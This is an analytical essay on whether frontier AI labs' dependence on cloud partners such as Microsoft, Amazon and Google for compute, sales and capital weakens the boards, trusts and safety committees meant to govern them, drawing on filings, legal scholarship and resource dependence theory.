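# Does dependence on big-tech partners hollow out the safety governance of AI labs?

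## Frontier labs, their safety governance and their big-tech partners

Frontier labs are companies that train some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic both state in their founding documents that they exist to develop very powerful AI for the benefit of humanity, and both have set up legal arrangements meant to allow that aim to come before profit. The boards, trusts, committees and published policies that serve this purpose make up a lab's safety governance.

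The same labs depend on a few much larger technology companies, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Google, for computing power, access to customers and money. Critics argue that this dependence hollows out the labs' governance by leaving its legal powers in place but making them too damaging to use. Defenders answer that a large partner gives a young company stability and security, and puts a check on its founders. To judge between these views, readers need to know what the partners provide and what each governance arrangement allows the people who hold power under it to do.

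### What the partners supply

The fullest public account of these arrangements is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency. FTC staff used the agency's legal powers to obtain internal documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. Those documents run only to September 2024, and the sums have grown a great deal since, but the partners still supply compute, distribution and capital.

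Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that a lab uses to train and run its models. Training sets a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that make it up. Inference is answering users' requests with the trained model. Both require huge numbers of parallel calculations, so labs use specialised chips, either graphics processors such as Nvidia's or chips that the cloud companies design themselves.

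Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. One cloud company wrote, in a document that the FTC obtained, that the quality of results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources" a developer could use. If that is right, a lab with less compute than its rivals would soon fall behind the frontier.

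Money alone does not quickly get an AI lab the computing power it needs. A large training run splits its calculations across many chips that must exchange results at high speed, so the chips need specialised networks, buildings, cooling and a great deal of electric power. Cloud companies, which rent out data-centre computing at very large scale, already had most of this and the income to build more. Microsoft reported $19 billion of capital spending in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it on cloud and AI. Some AI developers, meanwhile, had waited months for servers. When FTC staff reported in January 2025, developers could not buy the AI chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had designed, only rent them from the company that owned them.

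Partners have also supplied labs with computing power on favorable terms. FTC staff found that partner labs received much larger discounts than some of those advertised, though staff could not tell how these compared with other customers' private deals. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. The scale has since grown enormously, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

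AI labs need compute continuously for inference, which keeps their existing products running. If a lab lost its compute, those products would fail and it would lose the revenue that pays for its next model, which would also be delayed. A lab therefore depends more on its cloud supplier than on a supplier of office space, for example.

Labs reach paying customers partly through their big-tech partners. The large cloud companies, Amazon (Bedrock), Google (Vertex AI) and Microsoft (on Azure), each run a catalogue of AI models that businesses can use as a service. A company that already keeps its data with Amazon can add a model there without building or hosting one. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, used Bedrock this way for a voice assistant. Partners may also build a lab's models into their own software. Labs depend on partners less for distribution than for compute, because they also sell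 subscriptions directly and offer programming interfaces that let other companies' software use their models, though someone must still provide the servers for those direct sales.

Capital is the most visible of the three. By January 2025, publicly reported investments were $13.75 billion from Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion from Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion from Google in Anthropic. Much of this money returns to the investors, because the labs promised to spend billions on the investors' cloud services. In effect, the partners were investing partly in computing time. Fortune (2026) reported that Google held roughly 14% of Anthropic, under a contractual cap of 15%, and had committed up to $40 billion more. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Google and Microsoft were among the buyers in a $26 billion private placement alongside the offering, as Mascarenhas and Lipschultz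 reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. A stock-market listing gives a lab investors who do not also run clouds, but it does not supply the lab with chips.

The table lists the main pairs in order of age.

| Partner and lab | Began | Form at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Google–DeepMind | 2014 | Google bought the whole company |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 2019 | Investment, with Microsoft as exclusive cloud provider |
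| Google–Anthropic | 2023 | Investment and a cloud contract |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 2023 | Investment and a cloud contract |
| Amazon–OpenAI | 2025 | Cloud contract |

DeepMind is the exception because Google owns it outright. The other labs are separate companies with their own boards, and the legal instruments below were supposed to matter most for them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also develop their own AI models, so each is a lab's supplier, investor and, to some degree, competitor.

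### The instruments of safety governance

In an ordinary American company, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove them, and only the stockholders can sue them for failing in their duties. The directors choose and oversee the chief executive. Anthropic described this default in 2023 and explained that it wanted a different structure because these mechanisms all push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, a post by three governance specialists on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, draws on OpenAI's troubles to make the point that a chief executive, however famous, is legally the board's delegate. So whoever controls a majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive, and whoever can appoint that majority holds this power indirectly. Most of the labs' new governance structures are attempts to move the power to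 appoint directors away from investors.

One way to govern an AI lab for safety is to put a nonprofit in charge of a for-profit company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for compute and staff. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, after a reorganisation in October 2025 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's stake of roughly 27%. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares that lets it appoint all the company's directors and replace them at any time. The Foundation's own directors owe their legal duties to the nonprofit and its mission.

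A nonprofit board that disliked how the company handled safety could install new directors, who could then dismiss the chief executive. Under the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or its material assets, or to issue most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors. The memorandum gives the Foundation no specific veto over contracts to buy compute, though the Foundation could replace directors who signed an unwise one.

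The OpenAI Foundation's control over the company is limited in other ways. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, but others can also remove them, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain noted. Perhaps more important, the two boards share most of their members. When the new structure took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. A second was due to leave the company's board within a year and serve only on the Foundation's, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* relayed the criticism that the two boards were virtually identical. Directors who would have to overrule themselves are a weaker check than the legal structure suggests. An earlier nonprofit board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days.

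A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before offering shares to the public, says its directors must balance three things: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's company is also a public benefit corporation.

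The public benefit corporation form lets careful directors delay a profitable model without having to claim that the delay will raise the share price. But it does not require them to be careful, because they decide how much weight to give each interest they must balance, and the form gives the public no right to vote or to remove anyone. Anthropic acknowledged this when it explained why it had gone beyond the form. OpenAI's charter imposes a stricter legal duty on safety and security issues, where directors may consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests, though someone still has to decide which issues qualify.

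Anthropic's answer to the accountability problem is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the trust's legal structure, which they helped design as the company's outside counsel. The trust is a "purpose trust", which trustees run for a stated purpose rather than for named beneficiaries. The trustees choose their own successors, receive advance notice of certain major decisions, and may ask for information they reasonably need, although the company can refuse in some circumstances, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

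The trustees cannot act on the company directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which examines the share filing, points out that they have no power to dismiss the chief executive and would have to elect directors willing to do it. They would also need willing directors to stop a release. Being notified of a decision does not let them veto it. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues call a failsafe that protects stockholders. They add that the company, and groups of stockholders with large enough and long enough holdings, may go to court to enforce the trust, but they do not list the general public, for whose sake the trust exists, among those who may.

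The power to appoint directors also has no effect until the trustees use it. According to the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust had the right to fill four of Anthropic's seven board seats in early October 2026, before the listing, but one of the four was vacant. The trust's directors therefore had three of six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie.

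A board safety committee comes closest to having the power to stop a particular model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has no vote on the company's board. The California Attorney General secured OpenAI's confirmation that the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee can do this without first changing the board, but it cannot elect directors or remove the chief executive. Its authority comes from the nonprofit's board, which could change that authority after giving the Attorney General advance notice. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House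 official. Both hold seats that the trust fills.

The risk thresholds come from the remaining instrument, the published safety policy. In it, a lab commits to testing its models for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and says which safeguards it will put in place, or what it will withhold, if a model has them. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Staff and directors can cite the policy as a standard, and outsiders can publicly hold the lab to it, but it gives no one a board seat or the power to dismiss anyone. Because the lab wrote the policy and can revise it, its weight in a dispute depends largely on whether a board or committee will insist on it.

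Formally, some people at both OpenAI and Anthropic can change the board, and through it the chief executive, and a committee at OpenAI can stop a model. The partners have much less formal power. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic at the time of the FTC staff's review, and Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. But a partner may have influence without a vote. A safety committee might want to hold back a model whose sales are meant to pay the cloud bill, and which the cloud company expects to offer to its own customers. The committee would have the legal right to do so, but its members would also know that the company cannot run without its partner's data centres, and it is unclear whether they could still refuse.

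## The argument that dependence hollows out governance

Critics of these partnerships think that a lab's safety committee often could not refuse a partner the lab depends on, even if the partner had no vote or board seat. Their argument rests on five premises and needs all of them, so a good objection to any one would weaken it.

1. The lab needs inputs that it cannot soon replace. The main one is compute, and a new supplier may need many months to provide the same capacity. Labs can reduce this dependence over time, however. Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* describes how OpenAI's ties to Microsoft, once its exclusive cloud provider, loosened from June 2024, and treats the earlier worries about OpenAI's independence as almost gone.

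2. The supplier can therefore impose large costs on the lab. It need not switch off any servers, since it can also delay new capacity, charge more when a contract comes up for renewal or decline to invest again. But a partner that holds shares in the lab and sells the lab's models would lose money by harming it, so the lab may not believe the threat.

3. On some decisions, the supplier's interest conflicts with the lab's safety mission. The supplier earns money when a model goes on sale, while people outside both companies bear much of the harm if the model is dangerous. Against this, a cloud company has corporate customers and a reputation to protect, and may be more cautious than a young lab about releasing something unsafe.

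4. The people who hold governance powers yield to these costs, or anticipate them and avoid a confrontation. A director who knows the size of the cloud bill does not need to hear a threat. But outsiders rarely learn why a board acted, and directors who approve a release may simply have judged the model safe.

5. Nothing else offsets the pressure, whether the law, rival suppliers or founders with enough votes to resist. In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, the legal scholars Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) considered who might defend OpenAI's charitable purpose. They named state attorneys general and the federal tax authority, but expected depleted budgets to make it hard for either to intervene effectively. The California Attorney General's 2025 agreement with OpenAI is evidence that a regulator can do more than they expected, and a lab with two cloud suppliers can play one against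 the other.

### Three forms of hollowing out

If the premises hold, dependence on a partner hollows out safety governance, meaning that mission guardians keep their legal powers but those powers lose their force. Mission guardians are the people or bodies who can legally overrule investors for the sake of a company's mission. This hollowing out can take three forms.

A power is unusable when the people who hold it want to use it but would fail or destroy the lab by trying. For example, trustees might have the right to replace a board but know that the cloud company would respond by withholding the chips for the next model.

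A lab trades away a governance power when it signs a contract that makes the power ineffective. Suppose a lab promises to deliver every new model to its partner by a fixed date. Its safety committee still has the right to halt a release, but using that right would break the contract.

Guardians may never use a power because they expect the partner's displeasure, even if they could withstand the consequences. This form of hollowing out is the hardest to detect, because a board that kept quiet out of fear leaves much the same record as one that had no objections.

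### Published versions of the argument

The main scholarly statement of this argument is *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Its title uses a term that the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) introduced in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They used it to explain why a company may act as if its shareholders cared only about money when many also care about other things.

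In one of Hart and Zingales's examples, a company can make $100 of profit cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of damage to outsiders. The clean choice is better for society as a whole, because $150 minus $60 is only $90. A shareholder who gives the damage a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, votes for the clean choice if 100 is greater than 150 − 60λ, or when λ is above 5/6.

Suppose most shareholders would vote that way. A bidder who cares only about money can still offer to buy any shares people will sell at a company valuation of, say, $120, and announce that if the bid succeeds, it will buy out everyone else at a valuation of $110. Each shareholder does better by selling, whether or not the bid succeeds. Each holds too few shares to affect the result, so none feels responsible for it. They all sell, and the bidder switches the company to the dirty method. Hart and Zingales call this tendency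 amoral drift.

They thought the drift was probably weaker than it had once been, since American law and takeover defences now make such bids difficult. They attributed the remaining drift to a belief among boards, which they considered mistaken, that the law obliges directors to maximise share value. Several of the defences they discussed, including a charitable foundation with a large block of shares, move power from ordinary shareholders to a founder or a board of like-minded people. OpenAI and Anthropic later built structures of broadly this kind.

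*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that those structures guard against the wrong people. The labs were then private companies with few traditional shareholders. The danger came from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who share in a company's profits and also provide something it cannot do without. A supplier paid only in cash wants a stable customer that keeps paying, so it has some reason to prefer caution. But startups are short of cash and often pay in shares, which can rise enormously in value and so make a supplier more willing to take risks. Ordinary shareholders may want the same risks, but unlike a supplier of compute, they cannot stop the company from working. The chapter cites Altman's remark to an interviewer that work at OpenAI would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off the company's access to its servers.

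In this account, a supplier's shares in a lab give it a motive to push for profit, and its supply of scarce compute gives it the means, but either can exist without the other. The chapter's remedies deal mainly with the motive. A lab could pay staff in shares whose number depends on its safety record. It could also pay suppliers in cash raised through unusual debt, such as bonds it need not repay if it meets its social goals. Yet a cloud company paid only in cash could still withhold chips, and if it sold the lab's models to its own customers, a delayed release would still reduce its revenue. The chapter expresses doubt that enough investors would buy such debt and concludes that the public should not leave serious AI risks to private arrangements.

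The chapter's main evidence is Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, though it says it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI. It also holds Microsoft and the staff jointly responsible, so even if its account is right, it does not show how much dependence on Microsoft mattered.

Other writers emphasise different problems. The law professor Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, in December 2023. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarises his article as arguing that a company serious about a social purpose has to limit the power of its executives as well as its investors. Aprill and colleagues found little wrong with OpenAI's legal design at the time. The nonprofit controlled the for-profit entities through a company it owned outright, and investors had signed agreements that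 put the mission ahead of profit. But Aprill and colleagues thought these arrangements would help only if directors did their duty, and that staff and investors had strong financial reasons to want something else.

Writers on competition policy put more weight on compute and contracts. The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* accuses Microsoft of using its hold on infrastructure, and terms that kept OpenAI from working with Microsoft's rivals, to push for more control without taking on an owner's legal responsibilities. Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* warns that minority stakes, exclusive supply and access close to the board can together give a partner a great deal of influence without legal control. These versions of the argument fit the five premises best because they explain how a partner without a vote could influence a lab.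 But influence over a company's commercial policy does not establish that a safety decision went the wrong way.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) extends the argument to Anthropic and identifies Amazon's investment as the point where the lab's "structural vulnerability was most clearly created". This claim is about what could happen to Anthropic's governance, so it does not depend on Amazon having influenced any decision.

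Scholars also disagree about how to fix the problem. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that the law require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. A lab could not bargain away a legally required committee, but its dependence on a chip supplier could still influence the committee's members. Some scholars reject the argument that dependence hollows out governance. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) reports on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, who worry more about unelected directors overriding investors.

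### Other reasons why a board may not act

A board can be weak for reasons other than dependence on a partner. One is board capture, in which a partner gets its own people, or people who share its outlook, onto the board. Captured directors do not want to use their powers, whereas directors of a hollowed-out board may want to but find the consequences too severe. Replacing the directors would cure capture but not dependence, because the lab would still have the same cloud bill to pay.

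The people entitled to change the rules may also do so openly, for instance if stockholders vote to narrow a trust's powers. Dependence could cause such a change if a partner demanded it in return for more compute. But a trust is hollowed out only if it still appears to have a power that it has in practice lost, and after an open change anyone can see that the trust is weaker.

Competition is harder to separate from dependence, because even a lab that owned all its data centres would fear losing customers to a rival. Hart and Zingales doubted that competition always drives out good behaviour, because if prices fall so low that even the dirty method earns little, shareholders give up little by refusing it. They allowed that a company fighting for survival might choose differently. They also left open what a company should do if a rival would take the whole market and cause more damage. A lab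 that thinks its competitors are less careful is in much the same position.

Employees who own shares can put pressure on a board without any help from a partner. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the example of a sale in February 2024 that let OpenAI's staff sell shares at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. People with that much at stake, and with skills that other labs want, can credibly threaten to leave. Writers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog compared the staff's part in Altman's return to informal unionisation, and warned that it could encourage employees elsewhere to defy their boards. Pressure from staff and pressure from a partner combine when the partner offers the staff jobs, as Microsoft did in 2023. How much the partner's offer adds then depends on whether the staff could have found comparable work elsewhere.

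Finally, a founder may want to move fast for reasons of his own. Aprill and colleagues thought Altman had apparently gathered so much power within OpenAI and Silicon Valley that he, not the board, was in charge. If they were right, a partner could have supported him without causing the board's weakness.

### A four-part test

To separate these explanations, the later sections ask four questions about each case:

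1. Did the power exist? Someone must have had a legal right to make the decision, under a charter, a trust agreement or a committee's mandate.
2. Was it blocked or left unused? The guardians must have tried and failed, given way, lost the power's effect through a contract, or held back when they had a reason to act.
3. Would they have used it without the partner? This means comparing what happened with what the same people would probably have done if the lab had not depended on that supplier.
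4. Did safety suffer? The lab might have skipped a test, weakened a safeguard or released a model too early.

A case that passes the first three parts counts as hollowing out, and the fourth part establishes whether it did harm. Charters and contracts are often enough to settle the first part. The third is much harder to settle because it concerns something that did not happen. Good evidence for it would be board minutes, sworn testimony or a written threat. Without such evidence, the fair conclusion is usually that nobody knows whether the case passes the third part.

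An invented example shows why the third question matters. Halyard, a frontier lab, rents all its compute from one cloud company. Its safety committee has the right to delay releases, and orders a twelve-week delay to test whether a new model's safeguards stop it from helping someone build a biological weapon. The lab releases the model after three weeks, with the tests unfinished. In week five, outsiders get past the safeguards using a method that the remaining tests would have caught.

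In one version, Halyard planned to pay its cloud bill from the new model's sales. The cloud company refuses to wait for its money and tells the directors that it will rent the chips reserved for Halyard's next training run to another customer. No other supplier could replace them within a year. The committee has no new evidence that the model is safe and would otherwise have waited the full twelve weeks, but it gives up the delay to keep the chips. Halyard's dependence on the cloud company has hollowed out its governance and reduced safety.

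In the other version, the cloud company agrees to wait. But in week three a rival releases a similar model, Halyard's customers begin to leave, and the committee ends the delay to keep them. The release date, the unfinished tests and the harm are the same in both versions, but here the cause is ordinary competition. The committee would have made the same choice if Halyard had owned its data centres.

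The two causes can also act together. The rival's launch might reduce Halyard's sales so much that it could not pay a cloud company that refused to wait. If the committee would have held out for eight weeks of testing with a supplier willing to wait, competition would account for four of the nine weeks lost and dependence for five.

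## How much labs and cloud companies depend on each other

The cloud company in the Halyard example could threaten the lab because it had another customer for its chips, while the lab had no other supplier. Real labs and cloud companies usually need each other to some extent. Resource dependence theory, from the sociology of organisations, gives a way to compare how much each side depends on the other.

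### Resource dependence theory

The American sociologist Richard Emerson set out the basic idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). In his account, A's dependence on B rises with how much A values what B supplies, and falls with how easily A could get it elsewhere. B's power over A is the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, and Emerson equated it with A's dependence:

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

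A seller has a lot of power over a lab that badly needs compute and can't buy it elsewhere. If another company offers the same capacity at the same price, the seller loses most of that power, even though the lab needs compute as much as before.

Emerson treated power as a potential that the stronger party may never use, so heavy dependence does not show that a partner has influenced a safety decision. He also described how a weaker party can restore the balance by wanting the resource less, finding other sources, becoming more valuable to the stronger party, or joining with others so that the stronger party has no alternative to dealing with them.

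Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik extended this reasoning to whole organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They distinguished the size of an exchange from how critical it is. An office may spend little on electricity and still be unable to work without it. They also described how organisations respond to dependence by merging with a supplier, signing long contracts, diversifying, or giving the supplier's people seats on the board. Some of these responses make the supply steadier but increase outside influence. Pfeffer and Salancik expected an organisation to resist a demand more easily if it controlled something the other side needed, or if other parties it relied on wanted the opposite.

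Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski argued in *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption* (2005) that earlier researchers had run two quantities together:

power imbalance = the difference between the two dependences
mutual dependence = the sum of the two dependences

Suppose a lab's dependence on its supplier is 9 on a scale of 10, and the supplier's dependence on the lab is 1. The imbalance, which is the difference between the two, is 8, and the mutual dependence, which is their sum, is 10. If the supplier's dependence later rises to 7, the imbalance falls to 2 and the mutual dependence rises to 16. The supplier can still harm the lab as much as before, but the lab can now seriously harm the supplier too.

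Casciaro and Piskorski studied mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. They found that mutual dependence made mergers more likely, while power imbalance made them less likely, presumably because the stronger company had little reason to give up its advantage. A lab that becomes important to its partner may therefore gain bargaining power but also become more closely tied to it.

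### Microsoft and OpenAI in 2019 and 2023

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI was a research organisation with hardly any revenue and a growing need for compute. It could have approached Google or Amazon before it signed, but the contract removed those alternatives by making Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft, with annual sales of about $126 billion, could have lost the whole investment without much harm, but it had a reason to want the deal. In a June 2019 email made public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's technology chief Kevin Scott wrote that he was very worried about how far the company trailed Google in training models.

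By 2023 OpenAI also needed Microsoft's servers to run ChatGPT, its main product. Microsoft had built OpenAI's GPT-4 model into its Bing search engine and its Copilot assistants for office work. It had no comparable model of its own, but its licence to OpenAI's technology would probably have let it keep those products running for a time without OpenAI's help. Both companies had become more dependent on each other, but OpenAI still needed Microsoft more.

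### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic's IPO filings of autumn 2026 contain much more detail than either company had published about the OpenAI partnership in those years. The amounts changed between versions of the filing. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports the amounts in a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports the amounts in the public filing of October. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* uses the final prospectus of 18 November.

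| Supplier | September draft | October filing | Final prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (minimum) | $111.1bn | $114.5bn | about $121.3bn |
| Amazon (minimum) | $110bn | $110bn | $110bn |
| Microsoft (minimum) | $31.4bn | $44.9bn | $47.2bn |
| SpaceXAI (maximum) | $84.5bn | $120.5bn | $120.5bn |

SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, both rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it. Its figure should not be added to the others because it is a maximum and theirs are minimums. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) includes it in the "at least" $389.9 billion pledged to the four companies. The minimum payments to the three cloud companies came to $269.4 billion in October and $278.5 billion in the final prospectus. The later figure is about 31% of the roughly $900.9 billion that Bercea gives for all of Anthropic's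 compute commitments.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes the three minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, and can end the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. The SpaceXAI contracts are much looser, because either company can cancel them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Yet SpaceXAI may matter most in the short run, because Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

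These sums show what Anthropic owes each supplier, not how hard each would be to replace. Anthropic owes Google the largest minimum, but in its April 2026 deal with Amazon, it called Amazon its main provider for training and "mission-critical workloads." In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, the exchange with Google is larger, but the one with Amazon may be more critical.

If Anthropic delayed a model, Amazon would still be entitled to its guaranteed minimum payments, so as a seller of compute it has less reason to hurry a release than a supplier paid only for use. This holds only as long as Anthropic can pay. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, more than $70 billion of purchases and leases falls due within 12 months, and more than $450 billion by 2030. Annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, and Kahn notes that many customers can cut their use or leave with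 little or no notice.

Anthropic could still survive a delay of some months. It held $131.65 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed its public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which raised roughly $91.6 billion before fees, excluding the shares its founders sold. A safety committee that wanted another three months of testing could hardly argue that the compute bill made it impossible. But the company might not survive a halt lasting years, because its bills through 2030 far exceed these reserves.

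### Sales through the cloud companies

Anthropic relies on the same suppliers to reach customers. Hindustan Times reports that sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Total revenue in 2023 was only $41 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, which makes the comparison less striking. Sales through these companies were about $4.5 million that year and about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of the rise in the share had happened by 2025, when 47% of sales went through Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

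The cloud companies bill these customers, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Reuters calculated that the fee was about 16 cents per dollar in 2025. Anthropic has warned investors that the cloud companies could favour their own models, and that they can see its prices and commercial terms. Companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk in a share filing, so the warning is not evidence that any cloud company has favoured its own models. Anthropic would probably lose less than that 48% if the cloud companies stopped selling Claude, since some customers would presumably buy from it directly.

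### What the partners stand to lose

Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI is easiest to see in its backlog, the money customers have contracted to pay in future. In January 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of a commercial backlog of $625 billion. That is roughly $280 billion. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue* reports that the backlog had grown to $677 billion by the end of September. OpenAI's share may have changed since January.

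Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI looks smaller when measured by current revenue. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion from July to September 2026, almost 11% of its sales. Microsoft could lose that revenue and remain very profitable. While compute is scarce, it could also rent some of the capacity to others, although finding new customers for $280 billion of it would be difficult. Microsoft now depends on OpenAI far more than it did in 2019, but it doesn't need OpenAI to survive.

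Anthropic's purchases matter much less to the largest cloud companies than to some of its smaller suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in the financial newsletter *Adding it Up*, divided the yearly value of each of Anthropic's spending commitments by the supplier's revenue. Each year's commitment equalled 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Google's parent, Alphabet, and 63% for SpaceX. For Nscale, a young data-centre company, it was about 23 times revenue. If Anthropic stopped paying, some of its smaller suppliers could be ruined, while Amazon would lose only a small share of its revenue.

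Amazon would notice the loss of its investment, however. It has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, and at the end of September it valued its position at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic valued the convertible notes in that position (loans that can turn into shares) $15.7 billion lower than Amazon did on the same day. Even on Anthropic's figure, Amazon had a paper gain of more than $200 billion. Microsoft reported a much smaller benefit from OpenAI in the same quarter, a net gain of $207 million after a loss of $3.1 billion a year earlier, but these quarterly changes do not measure what its stake is worth.

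A stake this large makes any threat from Amazon to withhold chips less believable, but it also strengthens Amazon's motive to push for growth. Anthropic's managers can use Amazon's exposure when they bargain over prices, but it does not directly help the trustees or safety committee. If a committee holds back a model, it risks the same revenue that makes the lab valuable to its partner.

### Dependence at three dates

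No common scale exists for these relationships, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Relationship | Lab's dependence on supplier | Supplier's dependence on lab | Power imbalance | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI, 2019 | High: exclusive source of compute, little revenue | Low: a small investment | Large, in Microsoft's favour | Moderate |
| Microsoft–OpenAI, 2023 | Very high: ChatGPT also ran on Microsoft's servers | Moderate to high: GPT-4 in major products, with a licence as fallback | Smaller, still in Microsoft's favour | High |
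| Anthropic–large cloud companies, late 2026 | High: compute and about half of sales, but divided among three | Low as sellers of compute, higher as investors | Moderate, in the cloud companies' favour | High with Amazon and Google |
| Anthropic–SpaceXAI, late 2026 | High for now: $3.1bn a month when complete | High: a commitment worth 63% of SpaceX's revenue | Small | High |

### Whether several suppliers make a lab independent

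Suppose Halyard now rents a quarter of its compute from each of four companies. If one leaves and the other three have spare capacity, Halyard soon recovers. If all three are full, it loses a quarter of its compute, which is painful but much better than losing all of it.

However, more companies can now make demands. If each of the four has an independent 10% chance of making an improper demand in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A committee that can tolerate losing a quarter of the lab's compute can refuse these demands one at a time. If all four companies want the same thing, the lab could again lose all its compute by refusing.

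Anthropic has found replacement capacity at short notice. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, the company secured $5 billion of compute through short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic said this compute cost significantly more than multiyear supply and was a main cause of that quarter's operating loss. Losing one supplier would therefore probably not be fatal, but Anthropic's September draft said it expected demand for advanced AI to exceed supply because of a shortage of compute. During such a shortage, four suppliers at full capacity cannot easily replace one another.

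The suppliers are also partly linked to one another. Anthropic's announcement of its May 2026 funding round, which the investor GIC republished, describes a joint agreement with Google and Broadcom for five gigawatts of Google-designed chips. Anthropic also says that TSMC, which makes advanced chips for much of the industry, has at times been unable to meet demand. Some suppliers rely on borrowed money. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports that Anthropic warned capacity might arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all if that financing became unavailable.

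Amazon and Google each gain if Anthropic uses more of their chips, and this competition helps Anthropic bargain over price and technology. But all three cloud companies earn fees when they sell Claude, and all would normally like a new model sooner. A lab therefore cannot count on one of them to support it against another over release dates, which matter more for safety than price or technology.

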